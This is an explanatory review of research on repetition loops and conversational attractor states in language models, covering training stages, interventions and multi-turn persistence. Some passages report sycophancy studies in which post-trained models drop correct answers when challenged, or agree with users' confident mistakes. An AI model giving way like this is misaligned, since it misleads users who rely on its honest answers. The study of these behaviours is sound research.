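Language models got stuck in repetition before preference-trained chatbots existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues showed that models such as GPT-2 produced dull, repetitive text when the software kept choosing highly probable words. Researchers call this problem text degeneration. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict text, so preference training can't have caused it.

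As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which changes how software picks words from a model's predictions. Welleck and colleagues (2020) instead changed the training that produces those predictions. Ordinary training gives a model a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. Their unlikelihood training adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each token that has already appeared and would be wrong as the next token, where p is now the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gives such a token a probability of 90%, the added loss is 2.3, but at 10% it is only 0.1.

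Feeding a model its own output can make it repeat itself verbatim even without preference training, though such repetition is narrower than the convergence of a whole conversation.

### How a repetition feeds itself

Language models contain attention heads, components that find relevant earlier tokens and carry information from them to the current position. Some of these, called induction heads, help the model copy. Suppose a text contains "the lamp went out" and later reaches "the lamp" again. An induction head finds the first "lamp" and makes the token that followed it, "went", more likely. After "went", the same process makes "out" more likely. Once the sentence has appeared twice, the head can draw on two earlier copies with the same continuation.

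Copying is usually helpful, since names and technical terms recur in ordinary writing. Repetition can also be a good prediction in itself. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats a single sentence for ever, and in all the others each sentence has a 10% chance of being followed by a repeat. After k repeats in a row, the probability that this is the endless kind of document is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1^k)

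A perfect predictor would therefore put the chance of another repeat at 10% to begin with, 18% after two repeats, 55% after three, 92% after four and 99% after five. This reasoning is sound when someone else wrote the document. In a closed loop, the model wrote the repeats itself, perhaps after one unlucky draw, but they affect its next prediction in the same way.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, observed this build-up in real models. The probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins, and then the model becomes increasingly certain of the next word. They also reproduced the effect in small models that they trained from scratch to find routes through a network of points. When one in 1,000 training examples only went back and forth between two points, a model that had started doing this became almost certain to continue. In models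 trained without those examples, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant.

### The training data or the trained network?

In that experiment, the self-reinforcement came from the training data. Li and colleagues (2023) found something similar in language models when they trained GPT-2 on collections of text that differed in how repetitive they were. The more repetitive collections led to more repetitive output. Weakening the model's attention to repeated words during training reduced the repetition.

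Other researchers look for the cause in the trained network, where they have found attention heads that copy earlier text and individual neurons involved in repetition. This is compatible with explanations based on training data, because the data shape the network. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeated training text does particular damage to induction heads. Researchers disagree about how much of the repetition the data explain.

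Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models with a simple test. It starts with two random tokens, adds the model's top choice for the next token, and repeats this using only the latest two tokens each time. Vera Zúñiga ran the test from 96 starts and counted how many ended with a single token, such as a line break, repeating endlessly.

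Pythia and GPT-Neo, two families of base models trained on the same collection of text (The Pile), gave very different results. In Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, 43% of runs ended at a self-repeating token, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo's 125-million-parameter model. The difference persisted in larger versions. The most common endpoint in most of these models was a line break, so the difference wasn't due to where the runs went. In the largest GPT-Neo, 59% of runs ended at a line break, but only 4% ended at a self-repeating token.

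So a model's training text and size together don't fully determine the outcome of this test. The census can't identify the other causes, because Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, the usual design for language models, but independently trained families differ in many other ways, such as their tokenizers and training schedules. The census also can't overturn Li's result, because Vera Zúñiga compared finished models, while Li changed the training data.

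A version of Pythia trained on The Pile with near-duplicates removed scored 43%, against 46% for the ordinary version of the same size. This seems a fairer test of the data's effect, though still an imperfect one, because the developers trained both versions on about the same number of tokens. Training on the smaller, deduplicated dataset therefore repeated much of it, which put some of the repetition back.

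The test also differs greatly from conversation. When Vera Zúñiga gave six models their latest 16 tokens as context instead of two, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of them. Adding nine tokens of text before the start could also change how a model behaved. Instruction tuning did not change the census category, even though it raised an instruction-following score by 60.5 points.

### Loops at different stages of training

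*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, instruction-tuned chatbots and reasoning models, which, like Olmo 3's Think models, write out their working before answering. The paper's benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems likely to cause repetition, such as calculating hundreds of digits of a square root or listing the moves for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The paper counted numerical loops, in which digits repeat, separately from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat.

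| Open models | Any loop, temperature 0.1 | Any loop, temperature 0.6 | Any loop, temperature 1.0 | Statement loops, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 25–42% | 16–22% | 15–20% | 0.2–2% |
| 5 instruction-tuned models | 15–53% | 18–25% | 6–21% | 0–3% |
| 12 reasoning models | 23–92% | 15–62% | 4–48% | 4–45% |

At the middle temperature, base and instruction-tuned models looped at similar rates, and nearly all their loops were numerical. Loops of whole sentences occurred mainly in reasoning models. Duan and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty to every open model, so these models may loop more often without it.

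Some of the numerical loops may also be correct answers. The researchers counted repeated digits as a loop once they ran past 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem required more than 500 digits. Yet one of their published examples asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. That number is 9,999 squared, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model wrote each digit as one token, the researchers' rule would count this correct answer as a loop.

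The three groups mostly contain different models, so the ranges don't isolate the effect of training. Gemma 2 27B is the only model that appears in both a base and an instruction-tuned version:

| Temperature | Base: any loop | Instruction-tuned: any loop | Base: statement loops | Instruction-tuned: statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
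| 1.0 | 15% | 6% | 6% | 0% |

Which version repeats itself more overall depends on the temperature, but the instruction-tuned version never repeated whole statements. In Qwen3, by contrast, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models produced more statement loops than their base versions at all three temperatures. At a temperature of 0.6, for example, the rate was 10% for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and 2% for its base version.

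Post-training can therefore remove statement loops or add them, but neither comparison isolates preference training. One method, Antidoom, uses preference training to counter loops by finding where a loop begins and training the model to prefer a different continuation.

### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models on problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive tokens, appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, all the reasoning models looped on some problems:

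| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, OpenThinker3's teacher | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

DeepSeek made its distilled Qwen models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on R1's reasoning. One of them looped more than any other model in the table despite having no preference training of its own, though it could have learned to loop from R1. But OpenThinker3 looped far more than its teacher, and if it had copied its teacher accurately, it would have looped about as rarely. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's extra round of reinforcement learning made little difference to how often it looped.

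The researchers attribute the repetition to errors in learning. Suppose a teacher model makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to restate the problem 30% of the time. The right next step depends on the problem, and the student model hasn't learned which of five possible steps it is, so it gives each one a 14% chance. Restating the problem is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely option, the student always restates the problem, although the teacher would always move forward.

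One AIME problem asked about pairing letters into two-letter words. OpenThinker3 1.5B, the student model, kept explaining that each word puts its letters in alphabetical order, until it was repeating the same sentence. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from there. The student looped in all five attempts, and the teacher in none. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for useful insights. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's.

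A different kind of error can cause loops even when every option is easy to learn. In one of the network experiments, the training examples took each of five paths equally often and started again after a dead end. The trained model slightly favoured some paths, and they were the same ones each time it returned to the choice. At temperature zero, it therefore kept repeating the same wrong paths and solved only 44% of the puzzles. Its second choice also tended to stay the same between visits, even though the model never took it, so copying earlier moves can't be the only cause of the loop.

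Raising the temperature fixed this second problem almost completely. The model solved about 99% of the puzzles, in about as many steps as a perfect learner would need. Raising the temperature helped less when the right step was hard to learn. At a temperature of 1, the model escaped its loops but took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner, because it still gave the right step too little probability.

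Larger models also looped less in Pipis's study. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping, but their results partly agree with Pipis's. At a temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped on 62%, 56% and 50% of LoopBench problems, respectively. The three Qwen3 reasoning models showed no such decline, so size may matter only for models that share a training recipe.

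### Longer answers have more chances to loop

Reasoning models write much more than ordinary chatbots, which complicates any comparison of how often they loop. If every 100 words had a 2% chance of starting a loop, a 150-word answer would have about a 3% chance of containing one, and a 1,000-word answer about 18%. The longer answers would look six times as prone to looping, even though the risk per word was the same. Loops also make answers longer, so length is both a cause and an effect of looping.

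Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several reasoning models to think in Greek and at first concluded that this had made a model loop 29 times less. But the original model's reasoning had a median length of about 1,000 words, while one fine-tuned version's had a median of 150. They withdrew the claim because all three of their loop measures correlated with the length of the reasoning. The correlation was between 0.44 and 0.85 for a rate per token, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for a rate within a fixed stretch of text.

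Dividing by length hadn't solved the problem, so the researchers instead compared answers to the same question and checked whether a model's answer was at least three times the typical length. This measures excess length, but an answer can ramble without repeating itself.

The same caution applies to comparisons between training stages. Pipis and colleagues used a looser definition of a loop for instruction-tuned models because their answers were shorter. Some of the gap between reasoning models and chatbots may therefore exist because reasoning models write longer answers, which gives them more chances to loop. Length can't explain why OpenThinker3 restarted its loop from a passage that its teacher could continue without looping, since both models were given the same starting text.

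### What happens when researchers break the loop

The simplest intervention is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. The usual version divides positive scores by a fixed number. A penalty of 1.15 lowers a score of 10 to 8.7 and cuts the token's odds by a factor of about 4, while a penalty of 1.3 lowers the same score to 7.7 and cuts the odds by a factor of about 10. Frequency penalties instead subtract more each time a token recurs, while presence penalties subtract the same amount however often it has appeared.

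These penalties can't distinguish loops from necessary repetition. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty of 1.3 to a small Gemma 4 model while it wrote Rust code. After using the command "writeln!", the model began writing "writable!" instead, which doesn't exist. Its refusals changed from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

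Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that penalising repetition could also damage reasoning. The penalty lowered the original model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and the Greek fine-tuned version's by 9.7. (They call the original a base model, but it was a finished reasoning model.) They concluded that the original repeats itself when it has no content to generate, while the fine-tuned version's reasoning depends on repetition. The penalty may instead affect Greek more than English. Greek text takes more than twice as many tokens per word in these models, so the same word fragments may have to recur more often. Applying the penalty to the original model while it reasoned in Greek would distinguish between these explanations, but that model never reasoned in Greek, even when instructed to.

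Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested a more selective penalty called DRY. It applies only if the next token would extend a copy of something earlier in the text, and it grows with the length of the copy. If n is the length of the matching passage and L is the length that the user allows, DRY subtracts

λ × β^(n − L)

from the token's score, where λ and β set its strength. With λ = 1, β = 2 and L = 2, a three-token match costs 2 points and a six-token match costs 16, which makes the token almost impossible.

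DRY cut the share of tokens that extended a repeated passage from 12.4% to 6.5%, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary repetition penalty. Changing the scores at random, just as often, had almost no effect. Some of DRY's advantage is built in, since this measure counts what DRY penalises. The ordinary penalty did more to delay looping. It raised the average number of tokens a model wrote before looping from 100 to 137, while DRY raised it to 107.

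Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that some attention heads lock onto a short stretch of recent text during a loop. Their software detects when this happens and deletes the repeated ending from the model's cache, its store of calculations about earlier tokens. On tasks designed to cause loops, this reduced their frequency by more than 90 percentage points. The result strongly suggests that recent repetitions keep a loop going. It is weaker evidence that attention starts the loop, because deleting the repetitions removes the text that makes another one likely, whatever the original cause.

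Xu and colleagues also say the cache stabilises loops. A cache that keeps all the earlier text only avoids repeating calculations, so it shouldn't change what the model writes. But a cache that discards old text to save memory could make loops more stable if it keeps the tokens that receive the most attention and these are the repeated ones.

Lazaridis and colleagues changed the weights of Gemma 4 models, which tended to loop on long factual lists. While listing the 88 constellations, one model got stuck on Volans and gave it for 41 of the entries. Altering two neurons reduced looping in the smallest model, and switching off three of 430,080 neurons reduced it in the next smallest. Across four models, the number of responses that looped on new prompts and random seeds fell from 46 to 12 out of 384.

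The researchers didn't find a general circuit for looping. When they repeated their search on other loops, different neurons ranked highest, and in some cases random edits of the same size worked about as well as the chosen ones. In some longer responses, the two larger models then failed in another way. For thousands of tokens, they kept returning to a fact they couldn't recall and correcting it in new words each time.

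This kind of circling can also come before a verbatim loop. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in looping responses by their internal representations, and found that a model often began cycling through the same few groups while its wording was still changing. A penalty on repeated words would miss this earlier stage. A detector based on these representations predicted 64–76% of statement loops, typically about 40 sentences early, but also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses.

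## Do attractor states appear during preference training or before it?

In the most direct test so far, exact loops appeared before preference training, and conversations became more varied after it. The MATS researchers repeated their self-play experiment on successive checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3, with five conversations per checkpoint. According to the model card *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, the 32-billion-parameter Think model went through the same training stages as the smaller one: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO, the preference-training stage), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

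| Checkpoint (32 billion parameters) | What the five conversations were like |
|---|---|
| Think, SFT step 1000 | Stuck on repeated phrases and safety-policy bullet points |
| Think, SFT step 6000 | All five in exact two-turn cycles |
| Instruct, end of SFT | Exact two-turn cycles of empty assistant phrases, starting between turns 2 and 11 |
| Instruct, after DPO | Varied, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot advanced |
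| RLVR steps 50 and 500 | The richest content, including physics, gene editing and glowing vampire squid |
| RLVR step 2300 | Four of five ended in "zen" |
| Think, released model | Two of five ended in "zen" |

At SFT step 1000, one instance listed the ways it could help, followed by a long chain of postscripts, and the other sent the whole message back. By step 6000 the instances wrote coherent paragraphs but sent the same ones back and forth word for word. The "zen" endings from late in RLVR consisted of leaf emoji and lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

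Olmo's loops were worst before DPO, which suggests that preference training didn't create them. Olmo could have learned to loop indirectly, since much of its SFT data came from chatbots that had already had preference training. But then it would be odd that the loops eased when Olmo itself had preference training.

DPO may not have caused the improvement either. The DPO data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model included multi-turn conversations. If the larger model's data did too, that model may have learned from them how longer exchanges continue, regardless of how the training compared responses.

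Post-training could still determine what a conversation settles on, since conversations looped on offers of help after SFT and on stillness and presence late in RLVR. The endings about stillness and presence resemble Claude's bliss state. Olmo never had Anthropic's character training, so that training isn't necessary for this kind of ending, though it may have contributed to Claude's.

It is unclear whether RLVR caused the zen endings. Every RLVR checkpoint had already been through DPO, which might have created a tendency that RLVR then strengthened. Developers also sometimes mix preference rewards into this last stage, as DeepSeek did with R1.

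Five conversations are enough to take the SFT loops seriously. All five at step 6000 ended in exact cycles, which would happen about 3% of the time if only half of all conversations at that step did. The evidence for a difference in zen endings between step 2300 and the released model is much weaker, and the difference could easily be chance. A model that ended 60% of its conversations in zen would produce four or more out of five about a third of the time, and two or fewer about a third of the time.

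The MATS researchers also concluded that the finished Olmo models have no clear attractor state. The models' conversations covered varied topics and sometimes fell into farewell loops, but they didn't consistently move toward one kind of content, as GPT-5.2's did with procedures. Olmo's checkpoints are therefore better evidence about where loops come from than about why a model such as Claude Opus 4 kept returning to one theme.

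### What the compression ratios add

A reader of the write-up tried to measure the repetition by dividing each published transcript file's original size by its compressed size. Compression software replaces repeated text with a short pointer to its first appearance, so a conversation that keeps repeating one paragraph shrinks far more than one that keeps adding new text.

The raw list of compression ratios is misleading because the files don't all seem to contain the same kind of material. GPT-5.2's conversations with itself had ratios of 10.9 and 11.8, while its conversations with Grok and Claude had ratios of 3.2 and 3.8. Ordinary English prose compresses about threefold, and a file that stored every message three times would compress about ninefold even if the models never repeated themselves. The low ratios therefore may not support another reader's interpretation that mixed pairs have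 richer conversations. One Llama file had a ratio of only 1.2, which probably means it was almost empty.

Files of very short messages also compress well whatever the models wrote. If each reply is a single emoji, most of the file consists of the labels around the replies, such as the speaker's name. Paraphrased farewells can repeat the same content and still compress poorly, because they share few exact strings.

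Comparing only the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think files removes some of these differences:

| Stage | Files | Compression ratios |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13 | 17.0 to 53.7, with a median of 30.4 |
| DPO | 1 | 15.9 |
| RLVR and released model | 4 | 14.6 to 17.3 |

This fits the transcripts, in which exact repetition declined after SFT. The ratios for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 files follow the same order: 20.4 after SFT, 16.5 after DPO and 15.0 for the finished model.

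The numbers can't show when looping peaked during SFT, because the four files labelled step 1000 have ratios from 17 to 54, even though their timestamps are less than two and a half hours apart. Either the settings changed between runs or chance has a very large effect. The list also has no files labelled with RLVR steps 50, 500 or 2300, so it can't confirm the move from rich conversations to zen. Anyone relying on even the SFT comparison should first check that the files hold the same number of conversations and turns in the same format.

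### Changes inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal representations partly match this sequence. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They fed it thousands of texts and calculated the effective rank of its representations, which measures how many independent directions they use. The formula is the same as for the branching factor, with each direction's share of the variation in place of a token's probability. If one of four directions accounts for 70% of the variation and the other three for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

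The effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. The RLVR model solved more maths problems than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches.

The changes in effective rank only partly match Olmo's conversations. An expansion under DPO and a contraction under RLVR would fit Olmo's varied conversations after DPO and its zen endings later, but at SFT Tülu's effective rank rose, and Olmo's conversations were at their most repetitive. The two measurements can differ because a model can represent a thousand texts distinctly and still answer them all with "I'm here to assist". Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and they didn't measure long conversations.

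RLVR can narrow a model's output without prior preference training. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. As training went on, the model's 32 solutions to the same problem became more alike in wording, logic and meaning, and most problems ended up with two to four kinds of solution. Wording also became less varied across different problems.

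Olmo's RL-Zero models, whose only post-training was also RLVR, kept 93% of their diversity on average. The difference may be partly because Zhang and colleagues mainly tested problems from the training set, and solutions to new problems were less rigid. In any case, it is not obvious why rewarding correct algebra would lead a model to send leaf emoji.

### Do chatbots fall back into base-model behaviour?

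The MATS researchers tested Olmo's checkpoints with their "base model mode" theory in mind. They thought the loops from early in SFT already looked like base-model output and became more coherent with further training. But they reported no self-play by Olmo's base model, so the resemblance is only their impression.

Base models also become repetitive in conversation. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected the base models Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B without instructions or a chat template. They started 50 conversations with sentences from novels, news stories, scientific papers and other sources. Each model continued the other's latest text, writing up to 50 tokens at a time. After 25 exchanges, 35 of the conversations had become repetitive. One began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and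 ended in a list of places such as the pharmacy and the post office, each introduced with "I like to go to the local".

This is good evidence that a two-model loop needs neither SFT nor preference training. Maiti and colleagues looked for repetition within each conversation, not for a common ending, so their result isn't evidence that base models all end up in the same place. The models also received only the latest message, unlike chatbots in ordinary self-play. A longer context might make loops harder to leave. One reader of the MATS write-up ran the small base model SmolLM-135M on its own output at a temperature of 0.5. With a context of 64 tokens, it repeatedly escaped from loops during a run of 100,000 tokens, but with a context of 256, it was stuck by about token 15,000 and never got out.

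Other evidence suggests that chat models don't simply revert to base-model behaviour outside their usual format. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B the words "Grace Hopper was" and collected 200 continuations from each. The chat version, which had been through both SFT and RLHF, received the prompt as plain text, without its chat template, but its continuations still differed from the base model's.

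The chat model's continuations formed four clusters, which Mohammadi called attractor states, while the base model's were scattered. The average similarity between continuations was 0.35 for the chat model and 0.16 for the base model. Mohammadi presents this as similarity of meaning, but the calculation uses shared words. On a different prompt, which concerned the head of a startup, the chat model's next-token predictions were also less uncertain, with an average entropy of 0.96 bits against the base model's 1.48.

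Mohammadi then changed "She was" to "She was not" in one of the chat model's usual biographies. The model produced a few improbable words that fit the change, then returned to a familiar biography. Lowering the temperature of the base model did not produce similar attractors. Janus ran the same kind of test on the reply about bugs, and this one has the same limits. The continuations were at most 128 tokens long, and the test shows only a return to stock phrasing within one answer. It also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT.

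*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports a similar contrast when models were restricted in the words they could use. The scores of three base models changed by between +7% and −11%, while those of the instruction-tuned versions fell by 17% to 48%. The paper's explanation is that instruction tuning teaches a small set of answer templates, and that a model gives a minimal reply when its template is blocked. Many self-play conversations also end in minimal replies, but in this experiment they were a failure that post-training had introduced, rather than a return to base-model behaviour.

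The evidence better supports a narrower version of the MATS idea. Chatbots may keep their trained habits but still use copying machinery learned in pretraining. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this machinery in 23 base and post-trained models. In every model, only 20 to 61 internal units were enough to identify repetition with high accuracy, and strengthening the associated activity made the models repeat themselves more.

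They then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat itself either more or less, and compared the main directions of activity in these units before and after this training. An overlap of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

| Training | Overlap with the base model |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0.92–0.96 |
| SFT alone | 0.69–0.71 |
| SFT, then DPO | about 0.60 |

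DPO therefore changed how often the model repeated itself but largely kept the structure it had inherited. SFT altered that structure, and later DPO didn't restore it. These results make it less likely that preference training builds a new mechanism for loops. But Wang and colleagues deliberately trained the models on repetition, and ordinary preference data might affect them differently.

The narrower version also explains why Olmo's loops at the end of SFT consisted of polite offers of help. The repetition could come from pretraining and the politeness from SFT. But this version doesn't explain why the compression ratios for the 7-billion-parameter Think model rose during SFT, from about 22 at step 1000 to 46 at step 43,000. If those files are comparable, repetition increased as fine-tuning went on.

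### Where do the themes come from?

Post-training might create a theme or bring out one that the base model already favoured. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue for the second possibility in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They found that answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after SFT in both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and that DPO and RLVR increased the similarity only modestly.

To find out what SFT had contributed, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these taught it to write metaphors, but none concerned the five test subjects, which included time and nostalgia. The model still developed favourites, comparing time to a river and nostalgia to a photograph. Adding one example of each subject's favourite comparison raised that comparison's share of the metaphors about the subject to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example that compared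 time to a sandwich did not make that comparison similarly common, and 48% of the model's metaphors about time still used a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a shared answer but not introduce one. Their own results show that this is too strong, because the sandwich became a shared answer when it appeared in five to seven of the 1,000 examples. That is a large share, but real SFT can use millions of examples, and a developer training a character may repeat the same traits throughout. A better reading is that SFT needs far fewer examples to amplify themes already common in human writing. Gratitude, farewells and spiritual unity might all be such themes, though the study did not test conversations.

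Some conversational habits do seem to first appear in post-training. In a test reported in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), models answered a question and were then challenged without any argument against their answer. Three base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always did so when their confidence was highest. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. This habit was already present after SFT.

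Two models that give way this easily will soon run out of disagreements, which is one proposed route to the bliss state. This evidence suggests that SFT is enough to start models on that route. But the test covers only two turns, and dropping an answer when challenged is different from escalating someone's compliments.

The test also shows how hard it is to compare base models with chatbots. Every model received the messages in a chat template, a format that base models may not have learned. The researchers left out the base version of OLMo 2 because too few of its second answers were usable. Even a model that gives usable answers may stick with its first one because it doesn't recognize the next message as a challenge.

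Removing the template, as Maiti and colleagues did, lets base models continue text as they learned to, but they may produce a shared document instead of a conversation. A chatbot tested without the template would lose the format it was trained on. Fortier and colleagues prompted base models to act more like assistants and found that their answers converged much as a chatbot's do. Such a prompt might help a base model sustain thirty turns of dialogue, but it would also introduce some of the assistant habits that researchers were trying to trace to post-training.

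## Do conversations with people settle or get stuck?

Conversations with people should be less likely to settle than self-play, because a person can introduce something the model didn't write. But models rely on their own earlier replies. In tests with simulated users, they often stick with an early mistake or drift away from their usual assistant behavior. There is much less evidence that these conversations converge on one ending.

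### What a person's turn adds

Many of the messages people send give a model a fresh start. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that 36.4% of users' follow-up messages in real chat logs made sense without the rest of the conversation.

The toy model of spiritual intensity shows what happens when a person echoes the model instead. Suppose the person's message has a share m of the intensity of the reply before it, and the model's next reply has 0.95 times the intensity of that message, plus 1. In the long run, the replies level off at

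1/(1 − 0.95m)

The limit is 1 if the person ignores the model's tone (m = 0) and only 1.9 if they match half of it. If they match it fully, the limit is 20, the same as when the model talks to itself.

The toy model leaves out older replies, which stay in the context window even after a change of subject. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complicated data, and later for code using a different method, t-SNE. The language model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote the t-SNE code correctly.

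They also replaced every earlier reply in the logs with a one-sentence summary. Across four models, the new responses were about 25% shorter, and a GPT-5 judge often rated them at least as highly as those written with the full history. With the full history, the models tended to rehash what the assistant had already said. Another chatbot had usually written those earlier replies, but when the researchers fed the models their own replies instead, keeping only the user's messages often worked about as well as keeping the full history.

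New input from a person can sometimes make a model's output break down. Users of the open model Apertus 1.0 reported that its output degenerated in long conversations, particularly when they switched languages. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers' benchmarks hadn't measured this problem.

### Does one refusal lead to another?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how well a model's behaviour on one turn predicts its behaviour on the next. They tested three open models on six sets of questions, running 100 conversations of 20 turns for each pairing of model and question set. Two sets tested refusal, two tested hallucination (defined as any wrong factual answer), and two tested sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's confident mistake.

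They then treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, depending on whether the behaviour was present. These were the average probabilities on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests:

| | Refuses next time | Answers next time |
|---|---|---|
| Has just refused | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Has just answered | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The researchers measure persistence by the trace of the transition matrix, the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. Here it is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous answer made no difference, both rows of the matrix would be the same and the trace would be 1.

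The second eigenvalue is the trace minus 1, or 0.57, which is also the gap between the two chances of refusing, 0.90 and 0.33. Each further turn multiplies that gap by 0.57, so it shrinks from 57 percentage points after one turn to 32 after two and 6 after five. The influence of an earlier state therefore halves in about 1.2 turns (log(0.5)/log(0.57)).

This figure can be short even though a run of refusals lasts 1/0.10 = 10 turns on average, because the chain spends about 77% of its time refusing wherever it starts. Even a model with no memory would produce runs averaging more than four refusals at that rate.

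The mean trace across all six sets was 1.31. This apparent persistence could come from the order of the questions, because the researchers had arranged them so that each one resembled the one before. Suppose a model always refuses questions about weapons and always answers questions about insults. If someone asks it ten questions about weapons and then ten about insults, it will seem to get stuck twice, even if it treats every question separately.

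When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared:

| Behaviour and question set | Trace, similar questions in a row | Trace, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 |
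| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 |

The paper concludes that earlier turns influence the model less after a change of topic. That may be true, but a model with no memory of those turns would show the same measured drop.

A better test held the question fixed and compared the model's answers after different previous states. It covered only Llama 3.1 8B. The traces averaged about 1.10, which means the previous state changed the chance of the behaviour by roughly 10 percentage points. For refusal, the effect was 17 points on one set and 5 on the other, compared with nearly 60 in the original analysis of all three models. So there is some real carryover, but similar questions probably account for most of the gap between 1 and 1.31.

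The researchers looked for signs of this history inside the models. They averaged the internal representations at the start of answers with and without each behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34–67 degrees for refusal, 15–28 for sycophancy and 6–14 for hallucination. Behaviours with larger angles also had higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When a model switched from one state to the other, its representation turned only about 77% of the way on average.

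Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, but a large angle can't be enough to make a model's behavior persist, because shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence and left the angles about the same size. A large angle may only mean that the model represents refusing and answering very differently.

### Does drift level off?

A slower change could escape a test that looks only one turn back. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tracked how far a model's next-token probabilities moved from those of GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. They measured the distance D as a KL divergence and proposed that it changes from turn t to the next according to

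D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g is a systematic push or pull, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g pulls D down when it is high and up when it is low, D should fluctuate around a stable level, which the researchers call an equilibrium.

In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier tone and personal anecdotes. Over eight turns, D fluctuated without growing steadily. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes between turns. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was

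change in D = 15.5 − 1.05 × D

which gives an equilibrium of about 14.8. They interpret the negative slope as a restoring force.

But independent random numbers would also give a slope near −1. If D is 10 on one turn, the fitted line predicts about 15.0 on the next, and if D is 20, about 14.5. The current value hardly affects the next one, so there is no lasting deviation for a restoring force to correct. The results count against rapid runaway drift, but eight turns are too few to rule out slow drift. The measure would also miss any drift that affected GPT-4.1 in the same way.

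Reminders helped most clearly in a second task, where the models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6–12%. A judge's rating of how well the models kept to their goals rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

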